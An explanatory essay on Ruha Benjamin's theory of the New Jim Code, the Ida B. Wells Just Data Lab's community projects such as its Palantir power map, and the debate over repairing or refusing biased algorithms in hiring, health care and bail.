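# Ruha Benjamin's New Jim Code and the work of the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab

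## What the New Jim Code claims

The New Jim Code is the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's name for new technologies that reproduce racial inequality while appearing neutral or even progressive. Benjamin set out the idea in *Race After Technology* (2019). In her edited collection *Captivating Technology* (2019), other scholars examine how the tools of policing and prisons have spread to hospitals, banks, schools and shops. In 2018 she founded the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab at Princeton University, which works with community organisations on data and technology. Bowdoin's *Ruha Benjamin Reimagines Technology, Shares Ideas for Dismantling Discriminatory Design* (2023) lists her as Princeton's Alexander Stewart 1886 Professor of African American Studies.

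The argument began with a talk titled "Are Robots Racist?". Benjamin recalls in *The New Artificial Intelligentsia* (2024) that she gave it at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in the autumn of 2016, after a run of news stories about biased algorithms caught her attention. Her book argues that robots can be racist because racism does not require a person who means harm.

### Jim Crow, old and new

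Jim Crow was the title character of an 1832 minstrel show that mocked Black people. His name became shorthand for the laws and customs that enforced racial segregation in the United States from the late nineteenth century to the 1960s. Those laws referred to race explicitly, so anyone who read them could see whom they excluded.

Michelle Alexander, a civil rights lawyer, argued in *The New Jim Crow* that mass incarceration rebuilt much of the Jim Crow order after its explicit laws had gone. Criminal law does not mention race, but it labels people "criminal", and that label permits restrictions on where they may live and work. Because the people labelled are disproportionately Black, a formally colour-blind system produces what Alexander calls a racial caste. In *The New Jim Code*, the introduction to *Race After Technology*, Benjamin adopts Alexander's account of the shift from open to disguised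 discrimination and asks what happens when the disguise moves from legal code to computer code.

One of Benjamin's examples is a policy that involved no software. The first Trump administration proposed work requirements for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. Some Republican-controlled states found a way to exempt residents of areas with high unemployment. Poor white people in the countryside could qualify for the exemption, but most Black people in the cities could not, because the prosperous suburbs around them lowered the local unemployment rate. Such a rule doesn't mention race but uses geography as a proxy for it, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for another. Software that sorts people by postcode or spending can work in the same way, but it uses many more variables and far fewer people can read its rules.

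### The definition

Benjamin defines the New Jim Code as the use of new technologies that "reflect and reproduce existing inequities" but that people promote and accept as more objective or progressive than the discrimination of an earlier era. This definition contains three claims, and a technology could satisfy one without the others.

The claim that technology reflects inequity is about where the technology's content comes from. Computer scientists at Princeton examined a popular algorithm trained on ordinary human writing from the internet. It linked white-sounding names with pleasant words and Black-sounding names with unpleasant ones, the same associations psychologists had already found in people. An older experiment suggests how such associations can affect job applicants. Those with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than otherwise identical applicants with Black-sounding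 names, a gap the researchers equated with eight years of work experience.

Reproduction is a stronger charge, because it means that a system's output causes further discrimination. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google and got results suggesting that she had a criminal record. She then found that Black names brought up arrest records at a much higher rate than white names did. Benjamin cites danah boyd and M. C. Elish of the Data & Society research institute, who explain that Google's system favoured whatever past users had clicked on. Some of those users had clicked in racially discriminating patterns, and the system then applied their preferences to everyone else's results. An employer who had never clicked that way would see the same suggestion of an arrest when looking up an applicant.

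With the New Jim Code, Benjamin goes beyond a general complaint about bias by claiming that a system's apparent objectivity protects its results. A tenant can report a racist landlord but has nobody obvious to report for a bad score, since the landlord can point to the score and the company that sold it can point to the data. Benjamin argues that designers put judgments into a system and then treat its racist results as something that came from outside, so that racism is both "magnified and buried". Her example is California's gang database, where 87 percent of the people listed were Black or Latino. An audit also found babies under the age of one, some of them supposedly "self-described gang members", and records that would stay on file for more than 100 years although federal rules required removal after five. Nobody would have believed a police officer who reported an infant's confession,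 but such entries stayed in the database until the audit.

Benjamin presents this protection as older than computers. She draws on the historian Khalil Muhammad, who showed how nineteenth-century writers used the new racial statistics to make a seemingly disinterested case for white superiority. In her lecture at Bowdoin, she summarized her argument by saying that technology is "reflecting and amplifying—and often hiding" inequality that already existed.

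### Why no racist programmer is needed

Benjamin judges technology by "outcomes and not beliefs". The linguist John McWhorter had argued in *Time* magazine that machines cannot be racist because they have neither brains nor intentions, and that nobody at Google had meant its photo software to label Black people as gorillas. In *Engineered Inequity* (2019), the first chapter of her book, Benjamin accepts his facts but rejects his conclusion, because courtrooms, banks and emergency rooms have no brains either and often produce racist outcomes.

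Benjamin's example is an insurance adjuster who enters a credit score into a formula and feels nothing about it. Credit depends on wealth, and the US government once used housing and economic policy to concentrate wealth among white Americans, so the adjuster's calculation perpetuates the effects of that policy. A Black adjuster would get the same result, which is also why she expects little from hiring more Black programmers if nothing else about the industry changes.

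In an interview, Koenig's *The New Jim Code?* (2019), Benjamin illustrates the point with the example of a car thief. If she caught someone breaking into her car, she would look at what he had done, not ask whether he thought of himself as a thief. She observes that people apply this standard to most harms but not to racial ones, where they demand proof of a person's state of mind, which is very hard to establish.

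Benjamin once wanted to drop the question of intention altogether. In Data & Society's *Race After Technology*, a recorded talk about the book, she describes telling readers of her early drafts to stop asking about it. Her colleague Tamara Nopper objected that nobody designs anything without intending something. The objection improved the finished argument by directing attention to intentions other than hatred, above all the intention to make money. A former Apple employee described working in 2015 on speech recognition for Siri, the company's voice assistant. His team was covering Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, and he asked his boss about African American English. The boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". The remark contains no slur or wish to harm anyone, but it implies that speakers of African American English were not the customers Apple had in mind.

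### Four forms

Benjamin divides the New Jim Code into four forms, which run from designs that amplify a hierarchy outright to designs that promise to remove one. The forms overlap, and several of her cases would fit more than one. She told her Data & Society audience that she had preferred drawing connections between technologies to sorting them into a table, and that some readers found this frustrating.

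Engineered inequity is the form in which a system explicitly amplifies a hierarchy. Benjamin opens with Beauty AI, which Youth Laboratories and its partners advertised as the first international beauty contest judged by artificial intelligence. Entrants used an app to submit a selfie without makeup, glasses or a beard, and more than 6,000 entries arrived from about 100 countries. The judge was deep-learning software trained on labelled photographs. It compared each new face with the pattern in those labels, taking into account wrinkles, facial symmetry, skin colour and ethnicity. Of the 44 winners announced in August 2016, 38 were white, and only one finalist had visibly dark skin. The creators expressed dismay that the robots "did not like people with dark skin".

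Their dismay may well have been sincere. The contest counts as engineered inequity because its entire purpose was to rank human beings and it used skin colour as a variable in the ranking. There is no correct answer to check a beauty score against, so the machine could rely only on the accumulated preferences of the people behind its training data. Benjamin finds the contest more than silly because the team also believed that photographs could reveal a person's health. If beauty indicates health and the winners are nearly all white, then dark skin comes to signify illness, an old eugenicist idea.

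In default discrimination, designers replicate social divisions by ignoring them. *Default Discrimination* (2019) opens with an example from November 2013, when Allison Bland, a media specialist at Princeton, was driving through Brooklyn and Google Maps told her to turn right on "Malcolm Ten Boulevard". The street is named after Malcolm X, the Black liberation leader assassinated in New York in 1965. Engineers had worked hard to get computers to recognise Roman numerals, and the software treated the X after a word as the number ten. Benjamin's point is that this was a success by the engineers' own measure. They had solved the problem they thought worth solving, without considering a name that every resident of the neighbourhood would know. She proposes treating such a glitch as a signal of how the whole system works.

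The error did Bland no harm, but the same inattention does more damage in criminal justice. Questionnaires used to forecast whether a prospective parolee will reoffend cover criminal history, schooling, employment, finances and neighbourhood, but not race. Benjamin argues that because racism has shaped all of these factors, the score partly measures how much racism a person has already experienced. ProPublica reporters studied the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found that the formula wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Predictive policing also creates a feedback loop. Officers patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily and so record more crime there. The software uses those records to map where crime is likely, and officers follow the map back to the same neighbourhoods.

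In coded exposure, technology fails to capture some people properly yet subjects them to heavy surveillance. Benjamin's *Coded Exposure* (2019) starts with colour film. From the 1950s to the 1990s, Kodak produced "Shirley cards", reference pictures of a white woman that technicians used to standardise exposure. Because her skin was the norm, darker skin was routinely underexposed. A photographer could add light for a single dark-skinned sitter, but this did not work when people of different complexions shared a frame, as they did in yearbook pictures once American schools desegregated. Black parents objected that their children's features were blurred. The industry took full notice only when makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained that film reproduced the browns of their products poorly. Competition with Fuji in Asian markets put more pressure on Kodak to change, and a card from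 1996 shows models of several races.

Black people in South Africa had the reverse problem. Polaroid's ID-2 camera had a button that boosted the flash by 42 percent, enough to bring out darker tones. The apartheid authorities used the camera for passbooks, which they used to control Black people's movement into urban areas. Anyone without a passbook risked prison, a fine or deportation from the city. The camera's use there is documented, but the claim that Polaroid designed the button for this market is conjecture. In the United States, the chemist Caroline Hunter, the photographer Ken Williams and other Black employees founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers' Movement and put up flyers reading "Polaroid Imprisons Black People in 60 Seconds". The company tried to improve conditions for its Black South African workers, but the activists thought this inadequate and kept up the pressure for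 seven years, until Polaroid left South Africa.

The two histories show that more accurate photography is not an easy remedy, because whether it helps the people photographed depends on who takes the pictures and how they are used. The parents of the blurred schoolchildren needed film that captured dark skin well, but the passbook office wanted the same capability.

Technological benevolence covers products that promise to remedy an inequality but entrench it. Benjamin writes that as public concern about mass incarceration grew, people looked for "more humane" alternatives, including the electronic ankle monitor. The reasoning is that prisons are overcrowded and cruel, while a monitor lets a person live at home and the authorities can still see where that person is.

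James Kilgore expected much the same when he left prison with a band on his ankle. His parole agent then phoned to say he could leave the house only from 6 to 10 in the morning, Monday to Friday. His home became a "carceral space" and his family became prison staff, he writes in Against the Current's *Punishing the Criminalized Sector of the Working Class*. The Appeal's *Abolition Means No Digital Prisons* quotes Johnny Page, who went onto a monitor after 23 years in prison. Page liked being able to shower without queuing, "but you're still in jail", he said. The article also reports a lawsuit in Alameda, California, against a monitoring company that charged people $250 a week to wear its device. The band can also collect much more than location data. In *The World is a Prison*, Albert and Delano (2017) reproduce an image from one product's promotional video showing a map of the wearer's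 movements beside a risk meter and a checklist for curfew, treatment, work schedule and drug tests.

Electronic monitoring is awkward to oppose because it is kinder than a cell. But for someone who would otherwise be released, it means confinement at home, sometimes at their own expense.

### The prison outside the prison

*Captivating Technology* also takes the ankle monitor as one of its starting points. Its subject is carceral technoscience, meaning science and technology that extend the logic of prison and policing, inside prisons and beyond them. The collection is organised by where that logic appears, whereas *Race After Technology* is organised by what a design does. Benjamin arranged the fourteen chapters in three parts. The first runs "from plantation to prison" and includes Anthony Ryan Hatch on prison food and R. Joshua Scannell on predictive policing. The second covers everyday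 commerce and includes Nopper on credit scoring and social networks. The third turns to liberation, with Ron Eglash on anti-racist science and Nettrice Gaskins on invention across the African diaspora, and closes with separate conversations with the sociologist Troy Duster and the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts.

Britt Rusert's opening chapter covers the Tuskegee experiments, in which US government doctors observed the course of syphilis in Black men in Alabama from 1932 to 1972 and withheld treatment. Rusert connects the experiments, usually remembered as a scandal of medical ethics, to what she calls the laboratory life of the plantation, a setting in which coercion had come to seem natural. This places their origins much earlier than a history of medicine would. Madison Van Oort uses ethnography, the close study of people in their own surroundings, to examine the surveillance of retail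 workers. She finds a "carceral imaginary" in the way employers watch these workers, even though they are not prisoners. Neither chapter depends on an algorithm with a skewed output. The collection's main addition to the theory is that a device can work exactly as its owner wishes and still subject people to prison-like control.

### Abolitionist tools and the fight over imagination

Benjamin uses "abolitionist tools", a phrase from the subtitle of *Race After Technology*, to mean practices and technologies meant to dismantle the New Jim Code and build alternatives to it. Both aims matter to her, and in the book's last chapter she traces the word "abolition" to Latin roots meaning "destroy" and "grow".

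Her leading example is Appolition, an app that the technologist Kortney Ziegler proposed on Twitter in July 2017. It converts users' spare change into bail money for Black people in jail awaiting trial. By the time of Benjamin's Data & Society talk, it had raised more than $137,000, and local organisations had used the money to free at least 40 people. Some listeners at an earlier event had worried that the app was giving money to the system it opposed. Ziegler answered that the court returns bail when a case ends, so each donation can free one person after another.

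Benjamin compares Appolition with Promise, a start-up backed by the rapper Jay-Z that also addresses detention before trial. Promise tracks people through an app and GPS, which in her judgment makes it easier to lock them up again. She considers it a case of the New Jim Code, "dangerous and insidious" because it is packaged as social improvement. Both ventures get people out of jail, but Appolition leaves them alone afterwards. It gives its money to groups that were already posting bail, and Benjamin says that without that connection it would not be an abolitionist tool.

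A tool in this sense need not be software. In St. Paul, Minnesota, the police, the public schools and other agencies agreed to pool data on young people to predict which of them were at risk. More than 20 local organisations, with support from the network Data for Black Lives, formed the Stop the Cradle to Prison Algorithm Coalition, and the city eventually dissolved the agreement. The group Our Data Bodies published a *Digital Defense Playbook* of workshop exercises and interviews from Charlotte, Detroit and Los Angeles. The group left out some strategies people had shared, because publishing them would expose those who rely on them. Benjamin calls this kind of withholding informed refusal, a counterpart to informed consent.

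Benjamin's critique of these tools rests on a claim about imagination, which she describes as "a contested field of action". She means that before anyone collects data or writes code, somebody has decided what the problem is, and at present a narrow group of people makes that decision for everyone else. The app Citizen, originally called Vigilante, uses emergency calls to alert its users to nearby crime and marks incidents on a map as red dots. Someone had to think of safety as knowing which streets to avoid before such a product could seem useful, and the residents of those streets now live with that idea of safety.

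The White Collar Early Warning System is a parody that applies the methods of predictive policing to financial crime. Its heat map highlights the areas around banks, its app warns users who enter a high-risk area, and its profile of the likely offender, assembled from the LinkedIn photographs of thousands of executives, is a white man. Every feature copies something that police forces or researchers have used or proposed in earnest. Benjamin places the system in a long tradition of Black scholars and activists who used data for their own ends. She names W. E. B. Du Bois, for his data visualisations, and Ida B. Wells-Barnett, who used statistics in *The Red Record* to document lynching.

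## How the Just Data Lab puts the critique into practice

In *Justice Begins with Imagination*, a How to Citizen interview recorded in September 2022, the host introduces the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab as the place where Benjamin does much of her practical work. The lab is loosely connected to the theory of the New Jim Code rather than set up to apply it. It first met before either of the 2019 books came out, and many of its projects involve no algorithm.

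### A workshop before the books

The lab grew out of Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, which held a "Year of Data" in 2017–18 and made Benjamin a faculty fellow. She helped organise several events there, including a symposium with the artist Mimi Onuoha and Lauren Klein, co-author of *Data Feminism*. According to the centre's *JUST Data Lab* page, Benjamin convened the lab's first meeting the day after a lecture by Safiya Noble, who argues in *Algorithms of Oppression* that search engines privilege whiteness.

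An all-day workshop, dated 7 December 2018 in the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab's events list, had three roundtables: housing and economic justice, public health and environmental justice, and policing and abolition. Educators, researchers, artists and activists discussed what teaching materials they could develop on these themes, according to the Center for Digital Humanities' *Inside the JUST DATA Lab with Trina Swanson ’20* (2020).

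*Captivating Technology* followed in June 2019, and *Race After Technology* came out the same year. The lab therefore can't have begun as a way to apply finished books, although Benjamin had been developing the argument in public since her 2016 talk on racist robots. Work on the lab and the books overlapped, and the third roundtable already paired policing with abolition, as the last chapter of *Race After Technology* does.

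The Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab says on its *About* page that it aims to "rethink and retool" how stories relate to statistics, power to technology and data to justice. The page doesn't use the phrase "New Jim Code", but "retool" recurs in Benjamin's work. The last chapter of her book is *Retooling Solidarity, Reimagining Justice* (2019), and the third part of *Captivating Technology* is titled "Retooling Liberation". The shared word is weak evidence that the book and the lab belong to the same project. What the lab's members say about data, and whom they work with, are stronger evidence.

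### What the lab shares with the books

Cierra Robson, a former student of Benjamin's who became the lab's associate director, explains the name as a pun. In Oetting's *Not JUST Data*, a Princeton profile of the lab, she says "no data are actually objective", so researchers must find ways to make data just, "as in justice". Benjamin's book similarly argues that an appearance of objectivity protects discriminatory results from challenge.

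The lab applies the claim to accurate, public figures, which the book mostly does not do. In the spring of 2020, statistics showed that COVID-19 was hospitalising and killing people of colour at disproportionate rates. Benjamin thought the numbers should have led to more resources for those communities. Instead, at a press conference in early April, a government official called on people of colour to "step up" and avoid tobacco, alcohol and drugs. This shifted the blame onto the people who were dying, even though the statistics were accurate. Benjamin argues that researchers should be "as rigorous about the stories as they are the statistics", which in practice means publishing a figure together with the history that explains it.

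The lab's model is Ida B. Wells, who in 1895 published *The Red Record*, an effort to count the lynchings in the United States since slavery. She also travelled the country armed with a pistol, visiting the sites of racial violence and interviewing Black residents, as Bethune (2026) recounts in *Ida B. Wells*. She combined testimony with numbers, as the lab wants its students to do. Robson calls the book "the tradition from which we come", and the lab's motto is Wells's sentence about righting wrongs by turning "the light of truth upon them".

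The strongest link between the book and the lab is the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a community group that opposes surveillance by the Los Angeles Police Department. Benjamin describes one of its workshops in the second chapter of *Race After Technology*, and in 2020 the coalition became one of the lab's partners. The workshop's facilitator said that the people she worked with might not know what an algorithm was but knew how it felt to be watched, and she insisted that their testimony was data. Organisers had asked residents what they thought police predictions were based on. One answered that if officers patrol only Crenshaw and stop only Black people, that is where they will find something. The resident had worked out the feedback loop of predictive policing without seeing any code. Benjamin, who grew up in the neighbourhood, treats the answer as expert knowledge.

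Nettrice Gaskins wrote the chapter of *Captivating Technology* on "techno-vernacular creativity", her name for invention that draws on the everyday practices of Black and other marginalised communities. She expanded the subject into a book, *Techno-vernacular creativity and innovation* (2021), for which Benjamin wrote the afterword. Benjamin also moderated the lab's online roundtable on the book on 12 October 2021.

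### How a project works

*A New Jim Code?* (2019), an account of a talk at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, records Benjamin's reasons for working through community groups. Technology workers had begun to protest against their employers' contracts with the state. She thought these protests necessary but did not want to wait for workers' sympathy to change the industry. She pointed instead to groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Detroit Community Tech Project, which support local campaigns and build technology for local needs.

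The lab acts on this preference by inviting community organisations that work on social justice to propose projects. Applicants name a contact person and promise to meet the students at least once a week. According to the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab's *Community Orgs* page, successful applicants get three to six undergraduates for eight weeks, each working up to 20 hours a week at the lab's expense. Depending on team size, that is a maximum of 480 to 960 hours of free research, enough for a report or a map but hardly enough for software that needs maintenance. The lab asks for projects with a concrete output that students can complete remotely. It suggests, for example, oral histories, inventories of existing policy, maps of private investment and analyses of the ties between public agencies and companies.

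Under this procedure, an outside organisation starts the process, which is a modest answer to Benjamin's complaint that a narrow group defines everyone else's problems. The lab still chooses among the applicants and requires each project to fit its mission. According to its *Get Involved* page, it also hires only Princeton undergraduates and takes no volunteers, so members of the partner organisation don't join the paid research team.

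For its largest known project, the Pandemic Portal, the lab chose a topic before choosing a community organisation to work with. In the summer of 2020, about 40 undergraduates worked on the portal, a collection of free resources on race and COVID-19. The lab divided the work into ten domains, ranging from hospitals, housing and prisons to mutual aid and the arts. Trina Swanson, a recent graduate on the testing team, told the Center for Digital Humanities that July that her group was still interviewing activists and would choose a partner later in the summer.

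*2020 Rapid Response Grant* (Garaffa, 2020) traces the portal's name to an essay by the novelist Arundhati Roy, who called the pandemic "a gateway between one world and the next". The students' products were more practical than the name suggests, and seven of them are described below.

| Team | Product | Main purpose | Connection with data systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Map of Palantir's partnerships, with a report | Exposure | Central |
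| Testing and treatments | Toolkit on COVID-19 testing and on protecting health information | Practical help | Partial |
| Housing | Playbook for tenants, made with the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project | Practical help | Little |
| Health care | Guidebook on Black maternal mental health and postpartum depression | Practical help | Little |
| Education | Interviews with high school students, made with Boston's South End Technology Center | Exposure | Little |
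| Prisons | Data report on pandemics and the prison system | Exposure | Little |
| Work | Story map on federal loans, made with Barred Business | Exposure | Little |

The education team's interviews, conducted over Zoom, are typical of the last five. High school students reported that their motivation, mental health and ability to learn had dropped sharply when classes moved online. Some had to look after younger siblings, and some had nowhere quiet to study. Although remote learning depends on technology, the inequality the team found was in the students' homes, and better software would not have solved these problems.

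### Following Palantir

The policing team wanted to know where health data might go once governments began using it to track infections. Its members feared that the data could be used for predictive policing or lead to the deportation of undocumented people. The fear alone can harm people, because those who distrust medical providers avoid seeking care.

Their partner, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, had been dealing with the same question in another setting. The coalition explains in *Organizing against and exposing LAPD's use of data to criminalize communities* that it formed in 2011 to oppose Suspicious Activity Reporting, a programme under which local police create secret intelligence files on people for something as ordinary as taking photographs in public. Hamid Khan of the coalition told the Social Science Research Council that the programme came out of the inquiry into the 11 September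 2001 attacks. The inquiry blamed agencies for failing to share information, and in 2004 Congress ordered the executive branch to build a system for sharing it. The coalition later organised against Operation LASER, a Los Angeles predictive policing programme built on technology from the data company Palantir.

By 2020 Palantir was also handling health records through HHS Protect, a data platform it had designed for the US Department of Health and Human Services. That July, the government required all hospitals to send their COVID-19 figures to this platform instead of the Centers for Disease Control's system. The digital rights group EFF reports that HHS Protect drew on more than 200 data sources that the public knew little or nothing about. A month before the hospital order, a coalition had requested government records on the platform, according to MediaJustice's *Just Futures Law, national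 and community groups, demand Trump Administration release its secret plan* (2020). One member of the coalition, Mijente, became a partner of the lab in spring 2021.

The students responded with a power map, a diagram of the ties between companies, agencies and people that organisers use to plan a campaign. They published it on LittleSis, an online database of such ties. According to the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab's *Policing & Surveillance* page, the map covers Palantir's public and private partnerships and the vulnerability of health data held by the company. A written report explains the map's significance. The team also produced visualisations of how some government contractors had misused data in the past, and advice on how people could protect themselves.

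A map of this kind shows separate contracts side by side. A hospital administrator sees a public health platform and a police commander sees an investigative tool, and neither has much reason to think about the other's contract. Someone who traces both contracts to the same supplier can ask what stops information from passing between the two systems, and whom to press for an answer.

Benjamin's critique of carceral technoscience applies here, because the students feared that HHS Protect, a health platform, would end up serving police and immigration officers. They did not test an algorithm for racial bias, and they would have had the same worry if the platform had counted every infection correctly. Benjamin's last chapter describes a precedent for their method, a map drawn by the Corrections Project. It put prisons and jails at the centre and extended to guard unions, construction companies,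 courts, property developers and the media, showing how many parties had an interest in imprisonment. The students did something similar for a single company.

A line on a power map proves that two organisations have a relationship, but not that a patient's record passed between them. In 2020 such a transfer was still a fear about the future, though later reporting makes that fear look well founded. Mother Jones' *Who Takes Palantir's Money?* relays a 404 Media report that Palantir was working on a tool for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US deportation agency. The tool maps potential targets and scores how likely each person's address is to be current. It reportedly obtains many of those addresses from the Department of Health and Human Services, and the White House had already given ICE access to data on people enrolled in Medicaid. The students' exact scenario remains unproven,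 because these data are not the infection figures that hospitals sent to HHS Protect. But if the report is right, information held by a health department did reach immigration officers through a Palantir product.

Other organisations have since taken up the same method. In *Palantir Technologies Inc*, the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, counts $435 million in ICE contracts awarded to Palantir between 2011 and June 2026. For *New map reveals Palantir ties with health systems and universities*, its researchers used public records requests to map the company's customers and investors. They urge the institutions on the map to sell their shares or end their contracts. The lab's students stated a milder goal of raising awareness of Palantir's partnerships.

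### Exclusion without software

Barred Business supports business owners who have been in prison. During the pandemic, the federal government offered small businesses loans under the Paycheck Protection Program. On its *Work* page, the lab accuses the responsible agency of intentionally shutting out formerly incarcerated owners. The students helped the group recount its resistance in a story map, a web page that combines maps with text and images. They also started its application for non-profit status, worked on a social media campaign and looked for grants.

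None of this required an algorithm. The obstacle was a policy that treated a criminal record as a reason to refuse help, which is closer to Michelle Alexander's account of the label "criminal" than to Benjamin's account of code. Filing non-profit paperwork has even less to do with a theory of technology. Benjamin's book leaves room for such work because she asks readers to think less about technology as a product and more about "toolmaking as a practice", but that definition is broad enough to cover nearly anything a campaign finds useful. The Barred Business project is good evidence that the lab is committed to its partners, but it does little to show that the New Jim Code guides the lab's work.

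### Looking for alternatives

In spring 2022, Kenia Hale, a predoctoral fellow, and Payton Croskey, an undergraduate, led Liberatory Technology and Digital Marronage, the lab's clearest attempt to build something. Maroons were people who escaped slavery in the Americas and formed their own communities. The project used "marronage" to mean leaving a system of control, freeing others and drawing resources away from it. It called a technology liberatory if it increased the freedom and wellbeing of marginalised people, especially Black people, outside capitalism and settler-colonial power.

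Each week the team chose a type of technology, read about it and looked for liberatory versions. The topics ran from facial recognition through voice assistants, biometrics and social media to online spaces for collective healing. The team spent the last three weeks on analysis, a prototype and a zine (a small self-published magazine). According to the lab's *Liberatory Technology and Digital Marronage* page, the team wanted to know how people could protect themselves from the state "while also being able to dance in the sun". This question is relevant to Benjamin's discussion of coded exposure, because people can escape a camera by hiding, but hiding also restricts them.

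The students collected their finds on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, as a toolbox for organisers. In the repository's introduction, *Liberatory Technology + Digital Marronage*, they admit that suitable tools were hard to find in some weeks and that they sometimes discussed harmful ones instead. They add that the lab does not endorse the technologies listed. Their definition partly explains the shortage, because it rules out almost anything a company sells. The shortage also suggests that technologies to criticise are much easier to find than technologies to recommend.

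The zine ended with five principles, which Hale and Croskey (2023) list in *Liberatory Technology and Digital Marronage*, the abstract of a workshop they led. Three of them restate Benjamin's argument almost directly: technology is never neutral, people need to expand their imaginations, and systemic problems require systemic change. The other two are to define technology more broadly and to put community knowledge at the centre. The zine follows Benjamin's books more closely than any of the lab's other products. *How a New Generation Is Combatting Digital Surveillance* (Croskey, Hale and File, 2022) reports that the team was then developing an app called Our Space from the project's findings.

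The lab also ran a Tech Freedom School in 2022 and 2023. Word in Black, a news collaborative, profiled the 2022 school, and researchers from the 2023 school were due to present their work at a conference on teaching about technology. The announcements on the lab's home page don't include a curriculum or results for either year.

Two artists in residence took the lab's work further from conventional research. Mimi Onuoha, who had spoken at the 2017–18 symposium, became the first in June 2021 and screened a short film commissioned by the lab and its co-sponsors that October. The lab's *Resources* page lists her film *These Networks in Our Skin*, in which she uses the cosmology of the Igbo people of Nigeria to imagine an internet rebuilt from the values in its cables. The film connects to Benjamin's argument through the idea that somebody imagined the existing internet and other people could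 imagine a different one, though it offers no design for engineers to follow.

Chanika Svetvilas, the artist in residence for 2022–23, asked about access to care in a survey of Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders who identified themselves as having a mental health condition or difference. For *Anonymous Was the Data*, she matched features of their answers to physical features such as a bubble or a twist, then 3D-printed prescription bottles with those distortions. Princeton's Hurley Gallery exhibited the work in September 2023. Svetvilas wanted to keep the respondents' individual experiences visible, which a bar chart of percentages would not have done. The work is the lab's most literal pairing of stories and statistics, and it again does not examine an algorithm.

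### Use and recent activity

Benjamin can report how much bail money Appolition raised and how many people it helped to free. No comparable figures have been found for the lab's products, nor any published account of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition using the Palantir map in a campaign or of tenants using the housing playbook against a landlord. Partners may well have used both without writing about it, as small organisations often do.

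Most of the available testimony comes from the students. Caroline Castleman of the education team said the high school students she interviewed were eager to keep talking and seemed to benefit from the project. Masha Miura, who worked on policing, said the lab showed how research at Princeton "can actually give back to these communities". One partnership, with the Twin Cities Innovation Alliance in summer 2021, outlasted its eight weeks; Croskey and Hale spoke at the alliance's conference in October 2022.

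The latest events with a full date on the lab's website are those around Svetvilas's exhibition in September 2023. An invitation to a discussion of policing and data "from Los Angeles to Hyderabad" appears above them, dated 8 March without a year. The Civic Tech Guide's *The IDA B. WELLS Just Data Lab* (2022), a directory entry last modified in April 2025, lists the lab as active. No project dated between 2024 and 2026 was found, but this may be because the lab updates its website infrequently, not because its students have stopped working.

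## Whether biased systems should be repaired or refused

People who agree that an algorithm is biased can still disagree about whether to use it, because they compare it with different alternatives. Economists who favour repair usually compare the algorithm with the biased people who would otherwise decide, or with a corrected version of itself. The activists who fought predictive policing in Los Angeles compared it with not ranking residents by criminal risk at all. Much of the dispute is about which comparison is fair for a given decision.

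### The case for repair

The economist Sendhil Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, contrasts two studies he co-wrote. One is the experiment with white-sounding and Black-sounding names on résumés, which Benjamin also cites. The other found racial bias in an algorithm that health systems use to allocate extra care.

Finding the bias in hiring took months. Mullainathan and his colleague Marianne Bertrand invented applicants, faxed their résumés to firms that were hiring and set up voicemail to record the replies. They learned that employers discriminated on average, but not which firms did. With the algorithm, the researchers only had to compare its scores for Black and white patients who were equally ill. They also soon had a prototype of a fairer version, whereas training people out of implicit bias has had a modest effect at best.

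Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan, writing with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, add that algorithms force people to be specific, which exposes trade-offs between competing values. This is nearly the opposite of Benjamin's claim that code hides discrimination. Both can be right, depending on who can examine the system. Researchers with a hospital's records can test a score on thousands of patients, but a patient or a rejected tenant sees a single result. Mullainathan wanted firms to preserve the data behind their algorithms, and he wanted a well-funded regulator with trained auditors to examine the algorithms. He wrote in 2019 that the United States had no such regulation, and that even better algorithms would leave the country's "deep, structural bias" in place.

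Mullainathan ends with a childhood memory. Soon after his family arrived in Los Angeles from India, they had their portrait taken at a department store, and only their teeth and the whites of their eyes came out clearly because the equipment had been set up for white skin. He concludes that a camera is much easier to fix than a prejudiced photographer. Benjamin's history of film suggests caution, because Polaroid's passbook camera captured dark skin well and was used to enforce apartheid.

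### Bail, simulated and real

The best-known numbers supporting repair come from a 2018 study of bail in New York by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three co-authors. A bail judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the judges in this study were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. That made their decisions easier to compare with a prediction than sentencing decisions, which also reflect ideas about just punishment.

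The comparison still had a serious gap, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Released defendants with similar records are an unreliable guide, because the judge may have noticed something that the records omit. The comparison therefore relied on courts' random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. Because of this, the people released by a lenient judge show how some of those jailed by a strict judge would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions.

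"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" found that judges released people with a predicted risk of 75 percent almost as often as people with a risk of 48 percent. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk rather than concentrating on the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. In simulations, following the algorithm could cut crime, which here mostly meant failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. It could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.

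These gains assume that courts do what the algorithm recommends. The first randomised trial in real courts used a simpler tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants on nine factors. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who decided without it. One analysis also found the tool unnecessarily harsh compared with judges deciding alone. The trial is a reason not to treat 41.9 percent as a forecast, though it doesn't refute the New York simulation, which used a different algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

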